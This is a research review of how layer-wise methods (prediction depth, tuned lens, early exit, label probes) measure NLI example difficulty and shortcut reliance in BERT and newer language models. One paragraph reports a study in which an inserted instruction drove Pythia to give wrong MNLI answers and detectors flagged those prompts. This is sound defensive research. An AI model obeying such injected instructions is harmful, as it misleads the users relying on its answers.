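SNLI premises all describe everyday scenes, so a probe has fewer cues in the text and cannot use differences like those between arithmetic and advanced algebra. Negation, quantifiers and related features are weak substitutes. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) examined 3,113 pairs from ChaosNLI, whose 100 labels per pair make disagreement much easier to measure. These features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement and could not pick out the pairs on which people disagreed most. Choi's program flags words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only", which can reverse or block the usual inference from a specific term to a more general one. The hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful" contains no such word, yet 25 annotators chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

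Noisy labels are probably the largest problem in the experiment on human difficulty, followed by the small training set of 1,238 pairs. Topic cues probably explain much of the high scores in mathematics. None of the studies varies these factors separately, so their relative importance is a guess.

### Testing difficulty probes on ChaosNLI

No published study appears to have trained difficulty probes at each layer of a recent language model on NLI examples. ChaosNLI would make this possible because it has 100 labels per example, which keeps the standard error of a label's share to at most 5 percentage points, compared with 22 for five labels. At each layer, one probe could predict the entropy of the human labels, and another the probability that the model gives to the majority label. Comparing the two probes on the same examples would separate difficulty for humans from difficulty for the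 model.

Choi points out that the dataset contains only pairs on which three of the original five annotators agreed, so its range is narrow. Researchers would need to collect 100 labels for some clearer pairs as well.

The controls could follow recent work on other tasks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests difficulty probes on a type of task left out of training and compares them with surface features and shuffled scores. For MNLI, one could similarly leave out whole genres. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on those of other models, and does so separately for questions on which the models disagree. This comparison, like running ANLI examples through both BERT and RoBERTa, helps to distinguish a property of the text from a difficulty particular to one model.

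## At which layer does the network settle on its answer to easy and hard examples?

To train a difficulty probe, researchers need a difficulty score for every example. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) takes this score from the network itself, using prediction depth, the layer from which the network's provisional answer stays the same.

### A provisional answer at every layer

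Reading an answer from a middle layer takes a classifier. Baldock and colleagues used nearest neighbours. At each layer, they found the 30 training examples whose hidden states lie closest to that of the new example, and took the most common label among them. If $f_\ell(x)$ is this label at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y(x)$ is the network's final answer, the prediction depth is

$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\ell : f_j(x) = \hat y(x) \text{ for all } j \ge \ell\}.$$

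Suppose a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI processes two pairs. The easy pair has the premise "The actor paid the judge in cash" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The hard pair has the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The artist slept". The answers below are invented. E means entailment and N means neutral. Layer 0 is the average of the token vectors before the first layer.

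| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair | N | N | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E |
| Hard pair | N | E | E | E | E | N | E | E | N | N | N | N | N |

The easy pair has a prediction depth of 2 and the hard pair has a depth of 8. The hard pair also gets "neutral" at layers 0 and 5, but those layers do not count because the answer changes again afterward. The definition does not use the correct label, so a pair also has a depth of 2 if the network settles on a wrong answer at layer 2.

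### Results on image classifiers

Baldock and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a plain network with seven hidden layers. Their four datasets included CIFAR10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

To relate depth to accuracy, the researchers trained 250 networks per dataset, each time leaving out a random tenth of the training images. The networks were more often right about left-out images when their answers settled in early layers. They also agreed with each other more on these images, though sometimes on a wrong class. Early settling is therefore better evidence that other networks would agree than that the answer is correct.

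Images on which the network settled early also had larger margins. The output margin is the gap between the network's two highest scores, and the input margin is the smallest change to the image that would change the answer. Across 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR10, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the output margin and −0.69 with an estimate of the input margin. Baldock and colleagues then trained a network with a loss that does not reward confidence. This network's average output margin was 0.0002, compared with 16 after ordinary training, and it clustered images of the same class together only in its last layers. This is weak evidence that small margins cause late settling, because the two training runs also used different optimisation methods and learning rates.

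On all four datasets, images with a low prediction depth also tended to be learned earlier, as measured by the iteration learned, the training step after which the network's answer to an example no longer changes. In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR10 training images random labels. Early in training, the network assigned these images to their original classes, and it learned the random labels only later. In the trained network, the original class likewise appeared in earlier layers and the assigned label in later ones. If NLI models behave the same way, a mislabelled training pair could have a high prediction depth even though any reader would find it easy.

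#### Four kinds of difficulty

The same image can have one depth when the network has trained on it and another when it has not. Combining the two gives four extreme cases, which Baldock and colleagues illustrate with CIFAR10's birds:

| Kind of example | Depth when left out of training | Depth when trained on | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | low | low | small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | low | high | birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
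| Ambiguous unless the label is given | high | low | ostriches |
| Ambiguous | high | high | unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

A BERT trained on MNLI would probably represent a HANS pair such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge" as an entailment, although it isn't one, and might settle on that answer in an early layer.

Images that are ambiguous without their label often start out near their correct class and drift away from it in later layers. On the 100 clearest cases in CIFAR10, ResNet18 was right 25% of the time, while the nearest-neighbour classifier at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. The gain is this large partly because Baldock and colleagues chose images with a low depth in training, which means that early layers already place them near others with the same label. Finding such images therefore requires the label.

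### The tuned lens

The logit lens, a method from 2020, gets provisional answers from a language model by applying the model's final output step directly to the hidden state of an earlier layer. The method often fails because layers represent the same information in different ways. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often the last word the model had read.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a learned linear map for each layer:

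$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

The tuned lens uses the $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ that bring its result as close as possible to the model's final output. A label probe learns from correct labels, so it may find an answer that the model never gives. The tuned lens is not trained on those labels, which makes it suitable for measuring when the model settles on an answer.

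To check whether the resulting prediction depth measures difficulty, they compared it with the iteration learned in Pythia 12B, a language model with 143 evenly spaced checkpoints from its training. The model received no fine-tuning or worked examples for the tasks. These are four of the eleven tasks in the results:

| Task | Correlation, tuned lens | Correlation, logit lens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
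| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
| RTE (an older NLI dataset with two labels) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |

All the tuned-lens correlations were positive, but RTE and MNLI had the two lowest, and they were two of only three tasks on which the older logit lens did better. Poor accuracy cannot fully explain the low correlations, because LogiQA had a correlation of 0.498 although Pythia answered only 21.4% of its questions correctly. Still, 40.4% accuracy on MNLI is not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so these depths are weak evidence of when a competent NLI model settles on its answer.

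Belrose and colleagues also used the whole sequence of provisional answers to detect prompts with an inserted instruction to give a particular wrong answer. On MNLI, the instruction lowered Pythia's accuracy from 54.3% (with worked examples in the prompt) to zero, and two detectors reached AUROCs of 0.98 and 1.00. But the instruction had almost the same wording every time, so a text search would have found it too. ANLI examples contain no such telltale text, and the model's sequences of answers to them may look ordinary.

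### Settling in newer language models

A model may rank one of the permitted answers highest before it identifies the correct one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on four tasks with a fixed set of answers, including NLI. The permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the models chose between them later.

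An experiment without the lens supports these two stages. Gupta and colleagues took a hidden state from a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice exam question. The model still chose one of the exam's letters when they copied it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late layer.

On the sentiment task, Pythia 6.9B on average favoured "positive" until the last layer. This bias would give positive reviews a low prediction depth and negative reviews a high one, regardless of how clear the sentiment is. If an NLI model favours "entailment" in the same way, entailments will look easy and non-entailments hard, so prediction depths are best compared between examples with the same final answer.

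Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that harder problems need later layers. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how much skipping it changes the processing of later tokens, $e_\ell$, and computed the average layer weighted by this effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

The score did not rise with the difficulty level of MATH problems, or with the number of facts the model must combine to answer a question. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples per level, which could hide a small trend. The score also differs from prediction depth because it measures effects on later tokens, whereas a model chooses an NLI label at the current token. They found that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction. An answer could settle later on hard examples even if every example uses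 the same layers to the same degree.

In long written reasoning, late settling can even accompany correct answers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, counted the tokens whose predicted distribution comes close to the final one only in the last 15% or so of the layers. Across eight model variants and four sets of mathematics and science questions, the share of such tokens had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy, compared with −0.594 for the total number of tokens. The correlation for each combination of model and dataset rests on just five groups of answers, and these correlations range from −0.657 to 0.976.

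This result is compatible with the one on images because it concerns tokens within an answer. Words like "and" tend to settle early, while the results of calculations tend to settle late, so a high share of late-settling tokens may just mean that the answer contains more calculation. The definition is also looser than that of prediction depth, because it uses the first layer at which the distribution comes close to the final one, even if the distribution later moves away.

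Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested a related measure against human reading times. A word's surprisal at layer $\ell$ is $s_\ell = -\log p_\ell(\text{word})$, where $p_\ell$ comes from the tuned lens. In a model with $L$ layers, their resolution depth is the average position of the changes in surprisal:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell - 1/2}{L}\,\lvert s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}\rvert}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lvert s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}\rvert}.$$

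In a model with four layers, a word whose surprisal falls early (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) has $D = 0.125$, while one whose surprisal falls late (4, 4, 4, 3, 1) has $D \approx 0.79$, though both end with a surprisal of 1. Across eight collections of reading data and ten models, people spent longer reading words with a higher $D$ than equally surprising words with a lower one.

Adding $D$ improved the prediction of reading times only slightly, about a third as much as adding the entropy of the model's prediction. The gain varied so much between collections that its average was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.37), although $D$ did beat a version computed with the layers in random order (p = 0.016). For NLI, one could replace the word's surprisal with the final label's. Unlike prediction depth, this measure would barely change if two labels with almost equal probabilities swapped places in a late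 layer.

### Early exit on SNLI and MNLI

Most of the evidence on NLI comes from work on making models faster. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes early-exit networks, which have classifiers after several of their layers and stop at the first one whose confidence reaches a threshold. The exit layer can differ from the prediction depth, because a confident early answer might have changed in later layers, and an answer that never changes may take many layers to reach the threshold.

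Schwartz, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, added classifiers to BERT-large at four of its 24 layers, numbered 0, 4, 12 and 23. They trained all four together with the rest of the network and adjusted the confidence scores to match accuracy more closely. The first classifier's confidence tended to be higher on examples where all four classifiers agreed, with a correlation of 0.44 on SNLI and 0.39 on MNLI. Its correlation with example length was much weaker (−0.08 on SNLI and −0.13 on MNLI).

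They also calculated how well the network would do if it always stopped at the earliest correct classifier. On MNLI, this would beat a standard BERT-large by 6.9 percentage points, so the network must label some pairs correctly at an early exit but incorrectly at the end. Part of the gain is luck, however, because four independent guesses among three labels include the right one 80% of the time.

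Training exits together with the network also changes what its layers do. Schwartz and colleagues found that the first exit did substantially worse than the same classifier trained alone, especially on NLI. *CascadeBERT* (2020) found that a BERT cut off after a few layers was more accurate than an early-exit network stopped at the same layer, and that exit decisions in shallow layers can be unreliable. An example may therefore exit late partly because the layers were trained for several classifiers at once, and not only because it is difficult.

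*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) examines models without this joint training. On some classification tasks, including two on recognising paraphrases, BERT and RoBERTa needed less than a sixth of their layers to match the full model's result on nearly all inputs. The paper attributes this partly to the tasks having only two labels, which means a random early answer matches the final one half the time.

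### When a shortcut settles the answer

Schwartz and colleagues also correlated the confidence at each exit with the confidence of a classifier given only the hypothesis, and with the share of the five annotators who agreed on the label.

| Correlation of exit confidence with | Exit at layer 0 | Exit at layer 4 | Exit at layer 12 | Exit at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only confidence, SNLI | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
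| Hypothesis-only confidence, MNLI | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Annotator agreement, SNLI | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Annotator agreement, MNLI | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

At the first exit, confidence correlates much more strongly with cues in the hypothesis than with how much annotators agree on the label. At the last exit, the two correlations are about equal. An example that leaves the network at the first exit is therefore more likely to contain a strong cue than to be easy for people. However, none of the correlations is strong, and the one with annotator agreement is limited because agreement takes only three values (three, four or five out of five).

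In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed that adding a shortcut can lower prediction depth in image classifiers. They trained one network on handwritten Japanese characters and another on the same characters with a white patch whose position indicated the class. The mean prediction depth was 5.25 without the patch and 1.06 with it. The network trained with patches classified about 8% of the original characters correctly, compared with about 98% for the other network.

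A similar difference appeared in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis. In a 121-layer network, the mean depth was 53.4 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75.3 when none did. The network's AUROC was higher for patients with a drain (0.94) than for those without (0.74).

Not every shortcut has this effect. Murali and colleagues stacked two pictures so that either one was enough to identify the class, then blanked out the top one. Accuracy stayed above 98% if the top picture came from a dataset with a higher mean depth than the bottom one. If it came from a dataset with a lower mean depth, accuracy fell to about 50% (chance) in two of three combinations and to 69% in the third. The networks mostly relied on whichever picture took fewer layers to classify. Likewise, a shortcut in NLI would lower prediction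 depth only if the network found it easier than the reasoning it replaces. That seems likely for a "not" in the hypothesis, because the network can detect it from a single token.

Murali and colleagues suggest treating a cluster of very low depths as a warning sign. This works for X-rays because radiologists find the diagnosis hard, so a network should not reach it in a few layers. Most SNLI pairs are easy for people, so a low depth on them would look normal even if the network had used only the hypothesis.

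Early settling therefore does not by itself show that an NLI example is easy. Suppose a network settles on entailment at layer 3 whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. With the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the premises "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" both give a prediction depth of 3, but entailment is correct only for the first. The second pair could also settle late, if early layers favour entailment because of the word overlap and later layers overturn it. Its depth would then reflect a conflict between the overlap cue and the sentence structure.

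A brief search found no study that measures prediction depth on HANS. Such a study could compare two copies of BERT, one trained on MNLI and the other on MNLI plus generated pairs in which word overlap does not predict the label. If ordinary entailments with high overlap settle at layer 3 in the first copy and layer 8 in the second, overlap probably caused the early settling. Entailments with little overlap would serve as a control, because a similar rise in their depth would suggest that the added training data delayed settling for some other reason.

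## At which layer does the correct label become readable when the shortcut fails?

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) tested whether the correct label can be read at some layer when the network's answer is wrong, which prediction depth does not show. They trained label probes at every layer of BERT on both MNLI and HANS.

### Label probes on MNLI and HANS

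They used BERT-large, which has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional hidden states. They removed the neutral pairs from MNLI and fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 25, 100, 1,000, 8,000 and 16,000 of the remaining entailment and contradiction pairs. They fine-tuned another copy on 8,000 MNLI pairs and 8,000 HANS pairs.

They then turned MNLI and HANS pairs into questions starting with "Does it follow that", each with a "yes" version and a "no" version, and recorded the CLS vector at every layer. On these vectors they compared logistic regression, trained with the correct labels, and CCS, which looks for a consistent yes-or-no direction without labels. The scores are averages over five runs with 2,000 examples each, and guessing gives 0.5. These are the logistic regression scores at selected layers for the two copies with the most MNLI training:

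| Layer | MNLI, 8,000 training pairs | HANS, 8,000 training pairs | MNLI, 16,000 training pairs | HANS, 16,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 19 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 21 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
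| 23 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux describe the scores as below 0.6 through layer 19, though the table, taken from their appendix, shows MNLI scores of up to 0.61 at a few of those layers. From layer 20 the MNLI scores rise steeply, while the HANS scores rise later and less. The gap between MNLI and HANS is largest in the last five layers. In the copy trained on 16,000 pairs, it peaks at 0.27 at layer 21 and then narrows, because the HANS score jumps from 0.57 to 0.69 at layer 22. In this copy, the correct label becomes readable about two layers later on HANS than on MNLI, and less reliably. The copy trained on 8,000 pairs has no comparable jump on HANS.

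HANS is slightly ahead in the early layers. According to the main text, this lead covers the first ten layers, but in the appendix it covers ten layers for the 8,000-pair copy and nine for the 16,000-pair copy.

### Scores by amount of training

To compare the copies, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux used layer 23, where logistic regression had worked best in preliminary tests.

| Training examples | MNLI, logistic regression | HANS, logistic regression | MNLI, CCS | HANS, CCS |
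|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (pretrained only) | 0.59 | 0.61 | just above 0.5 | just above 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The figures for the fine-tuned copies are the averages from the appendix. For the mixed training data, the paper's text gives logistic regression scores of 0.85 and 0.83 and a CCS score of 0.62 on HANS, but the five runs in the appendix average 0.83, 0.83 and 0.65.

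Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the pretrained model does not rely on the overlap shortcut, because its representations work at least as well on HANS as on MNLI. They checked this on a pretrained DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, which scored 0.68 on MNLI and 0.70 on HANS. They think that the shortcut emerges when the model trains on more than 1,000 MNLI examples, and that the difference between the MNLI and HANS scores measures how much the model relies on it.

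The CCS averages can hide large differences between runs. For the copy trained on 16,000 examples, the five MNLI runs scored 0.76, 0.54, 0.88, 0.52 and 0.55, so three were close to chance and none was close to the average of 0.65. CCS doesn't use labels, so a run can end on a direction unrelated to the answer. Failed runs may explain why the average for this copy falls from 0.81 at layer 21 to 0.59 at layer 22. The researchers found this drop surprising and suggested that deeper layers adapt to cues specific to MNLI. On HANS, by contrast, all 25 runs on copies trained only on MNLI scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

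The score also depends on the choice of vector. In preliminary tests on MNLI with the 8,000-pair copy, logistic regression scored 0.84 on the last token's vector and 0.73 on the CLS vector. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux chose the CLS vector because it gave better CCS scores. If this copy has a low CLS score at layer 23, the label may still be present elsewhere in that layer.

### Does the difference measure reliance on the shortcut?

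If the difference between the MNLI and HANS scores measured reliance on the shortcut, it should grow as the model learns the shortcut. Between 8,000 and 16,000 training examples, it grew from 0.17 to 0.27 at layer 21, but it shrank from 0.19 to 0.16 at layer 22 and barely changed at layer 23.

The HANS score at layer 23 also goes from 0.70 to 0.58 and back up to 0.72 as the training data grows. Variation between probe runs cannot explain this, because all five runs at 8,000 examples scored below 0.60 and all five at 1,000 scored above 0.68. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux call the drop unexpected and note that it is smaller at layer 24. The five runs probably share one fine-tuned copy of the model, so the drop could be peculiar to that copy. BERT models trained on MNLI vary considerably on HANS. BERT-base averaged 52.4% in *UNMASK* and 59.0% in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of methods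 for removing shortcuts. Fine-tuning several copies on each amount of data would show whether the drop is real.

More data also meant longer training. Every copy went through its data five times in batches of eight, so training on 1,000 examples took 625 weight updates and training on 16,000 took 10,000. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than ten passes significantly improves its HANS results in every setting it tested. The rise on HANS between 8,000 and 16,000 examples may therefore come from the extra updates.

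A more basic problem is that few MNLI pairs fit the shortcut exactly. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 supporting and 261 contradicting pairs in a training set of about 393,000. If the three labels are about equally common, removing the neutral pairs leaves roughly 262,000. A random sample of 16,000 would contain about 130 supporting pairs and at most 16 contradicting ones, and a sample of 2,000 for probing would contain fewer than 20 in total. Partial overlap is much more common and may also help a probe, but a score of 0.86 on MNLI must come mostly from pairs that don't fit the shortcut exactly.

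A probe cannot use the overlap rule to separate the labels on HANS, because all pairs have full overlap. The researchers appear to have trained a separate probe on each dataset. If so, the HANS probe scored low because the information that distinguishes the labels, such as who did what to whom, was hard to read from the CLS vector, not because the probe followed the shortcut. The network's reliance on the shortcut could cause this, since a network that predicts labels from overlap gains little from carrying sentence structure to its last layers. But the network may also never have put that information in the CLS vector.

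The labels also differ. The fine-tuned copies were trained only to distinguish entailment from contradiction, but many of the non-entailments in HANS are neutral. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" neither entails nor contradicts "The actor danced". A model that has never trained on neutral pairs could therefore do badly on HANS even without a shortcut. The Llama 2 model in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* didn't have this mismatch because it was trained on all three MNLI labels.

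The copy trained on both datasets scored 0.83 on each, which Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux take as evidence that it does not rely mainly on the shortcut. The scores fit the other explanations equally well, because its training data also included neutral pairs and sentences from every HANS category. Training a copy without some of the HANS templates, then probing it only on those, would show whether it had learned the task or just the templates.

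A more direct test would train the probe on MNLI and apply it to HANS without retraining. A probe that had learned to detect overlap would label nearly all HANS pairs as entailment, so it would score high on the half where that label is correct and low on the other half. Researchers would need to report the two halves separately for each version of the shortcut, as *Peel, Don't Whack* does for model accuracy. A correction designed specifically for the overlap shortcut raised the HANS average to 69.8%, but accuracy in the worst of the six groups was still only 38.7%.

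### How small probe datasets affect the layer profile

Cover's theorem implies that a probe on BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors could almost certainly fit even random labels on the training part of a run's 2,000 examples. Memorisation does not inflate the reported scores, because they come from held-out examples. But a probe trained on so few examples can miss a weak signal.

A simple model can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the hidden states of the two classes form round clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The best possible linear probe is right with probability $\Phi(\lVert\mu\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that has to estimate $\mu$ from $n$ examples makes a small error in each direction, and these errors add up. Its accuracy on new examples is about

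$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d/n}}\right).$$

The table assumes 1,500 training examples. The middle column uses all 1,024 dimensions, and the last column assumes that the hidden states vary in only 100.

| Best possible accuracy | Expected score, 1,024 dimensions | Expected score, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 57% |
| 70% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 86% | 90% |

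HANS repeats a small vocabulary in thirty sentence patterns, so its hidden states probably vary in fewer directions than those of MNLI. If so, HANS could score a few points higher in the early layers, much as Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux found, even if the labels of both datasets were equally readable there. They attribute this early lead to HANS being easier before the network has built its learned rule, but sample size alone might produce it.

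The same effect would make the rise on MNLI look steeper than it is. A signal that improves from 60% to 90% would appear to improve from 53% to 86%. A probe with more data might therefore read the label quite well at layers 13 to 15, where the score is 0.61. The effect cannot explain why MNLI is ahead in the last layers, because it lowers MNLI scores more than HANS scores. HANS is large enough to repeat the probes with 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 examples, which would show which layers improve.

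### Reading the label or recognising the template

In the 16,000-pair copy, a probe at layer 23 predicts the correct HANS label with an accuracy of 0.72, even though the model's answers on HANS stay near chance. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the model retains relevant information that it does not use. But they don't mention using different HANS templates to train and test the probe, so it may have learned to recognise templates instead, for example by treating "near" and a second noun as a sign of non-entailment.

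Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, provide a more extreme case. They generated NLI pairs about relations between people or objects, in which the hypothesis typically reuses the words of the premise. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" to nearly all of them:

| Example | Correct label | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
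| "Alice is a friend of Bob", so "Bob is a friend of Alice" | entailment | 9,374 | 99.7% |
| A is taller than B and B than C, so A is taller than C | entailment | 2,053 | 100% |
| "Alice is married to Bob", so "Alice is married to Alice" | contradiction | 2,869 | 0% |
| A is next to B and B next to C, so A is next to C | contradiction | 2,088 | 0% |

Yuan and Vlachos trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer was right. Since the model was right on almost every entailment and wrong on every contradiction, this is practically the same as predicting the correct label. The probe was wrong only 0.75% of the time in the first fifth of the layers, so the correct label was readable early, even though the model never answered "contradiction" when that was correct. But the four types of pair have different sentence patterns, and a probe could identify one type from the repeated name.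 Yuan and Vlachos used different names and relations for training and testing, but this doesn't prevent the probe from using those patterns.

Yuan and Vlachos then applied the probe trained on early layers to the last 40% of layers, where it was wrong 86.1% of the time. They suggest that contradictions move so close to entailments in late layers that the probe classifies them as entailments. That can't fully explain the error rate, because contradictions make up 30% of the dataset. Misclassifying only those would make the probe wrong at most 30% of the time, or 50% if the two groups were equally large, so it must also have misclassified most entailments. Reversing its predictions would make it right 86% of the time, so the two groups remain distinguishable in the late layers and seem to have partly switched sides along the probe's direction. They acknowledge that a general shift in the hidden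 states may contribute. Training a separate probe for each layer, as in the BERT study, would avoid the problem.

### Label probes in recent language models

In BERT-large, the MNLI label becomes readable about five sixths of the way through the network. It becomes readable earlier in two newer models, Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tiny Aya Global, according to *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. Olmo has 32 layers and was trained almost entirely on English, while Tiny Aya is multilingual and has 36 layers. Ramos Fernandez did not train either model further on NLI.

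The data came from SICK, a dataset of short sentence pairs with the three NLI labels, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. Ramos Fernandez gave the models each pair with an instruction to name the label, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer before the models answered. The probes trained on 4,439 pairs per language and were tested on 4,906. Their F1 score, averaged over the three labels, starts low, rises sharply and levels off in the middle layers. At the last layer it was much higher than the score of the models' own answers:

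| Language | Olmo, probe | Olmo, own answers | Aya, probe | Aya, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Spanish | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Dutch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Japanese | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Part of the difference has little to do with inference, because a probe learns from thousands of labelled pairs how this dataset uses the three labels, while the model has to follow an instruction and produce the right word. In Japanese, Olmo scores below the 0.26 it would get by always answering "neutral".

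The thesis includes a control task, which the BERT study lacks. Each noun gets a random label, and each pair takes the label of its first noun. Selectivity, calculated here from F1 scores, is about −0.2 in Olmo's first layers and becomes positive around layers 10 to 12, about a third of the way through the model. It becomes positive at about the same layers in Aya. At the last layer, selectivity is 0.14 to 0.26 in Olmo, depending on the language, and about 0.14 to 0.16 in Aya. A second type of linear probe, based on the mean hidden state of each class, gave a similar pattern across layers.

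The layer at which selectivity becomes positive depends partly on how well each layer represents the first noun, so it may not be the layer where the NLI label becomes readable. The control probes do best in the early layers and get worse in the middle ones. If the representation of the noun had weakened at an earlier layer, selectivity would have become positive earlier, even with the same scores on the real labels.

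Surface cues could also account for some of the profile. In the English version of SICK, the two sentences share on average 61% of their words in entailments, 66% in contradictions and 36% in neutral pairs. A probe could use word overlap to identify the neutral pairs, then use negation to identify the contradictions. Ramos Fernandez acknowledges that such cues may have helped the probes and that the control task does not fully rule this out.

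Olmo's probes transferred best between languages in the middle layers, and in both models brief retraining greatly improved most transfers while hardly changing the probe's weights. But a probe that relies on word overlap could also transfer well, because the translations preserve the overlap pattern. In Spanish, for example, entailments share 58% of their words and neutral pairs 28%.

Logical validity, a related property, is most readable somewhat later. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, across several language models, linear probes for whether an argument is valid consistently did best in the third quarter of the layers.

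The late rise in BERT-large may be specific to how that model learned the task. Pretrained BERT had no instruction training, and its CLS vector contained little information about the label. Fine-tuning on a few thousand pairs had to make the label readable at the last layer, and may have done so mainly by changing the layers just below. The Leiden probes also had more than twice as many training examples, so they could detect weaker signals. None of these studies compares the layer profiles of easy and hard pairs within one dataset.

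### Separating pairs that follow the shortcut from pairs that break it

A limited search found no peer-reviewed study from 2025 or 2026 that reports label-probe accuracy at each layer separately for the two kinds of pair. In the closest work, *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two language models with about a billion parameters on MNLI. Singh calls a pair shortcut-consistent if it is an entailment with above-median overlap or a non-entailment with low overlap, and inconsistent otherwise. All pairs come from MNLI, so the comparison avoids the differences in style and vocabulary that affect HANS.

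Singh trained a label probe and an overlap probe at every layer, but used them to compare the two probes' directions. The same setup could show where the correct label becomes readable on inconsistent pairs. The label probe's training data would need equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent pairs for each label. If most pairs were consistent, the probe could learn to predict the label from overlap, and its errors on inconsistent pairs would reveal little about the network.

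*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses a similar design for syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The misleading cue is whether the conclusion is true in the real world. For example, "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct recognised all valid arguments with true conclusions, but only 60.9% of those with false ones. It rejected 98.0% of invalid arguments with false conclusions, but only 67.5% of those with true ones.

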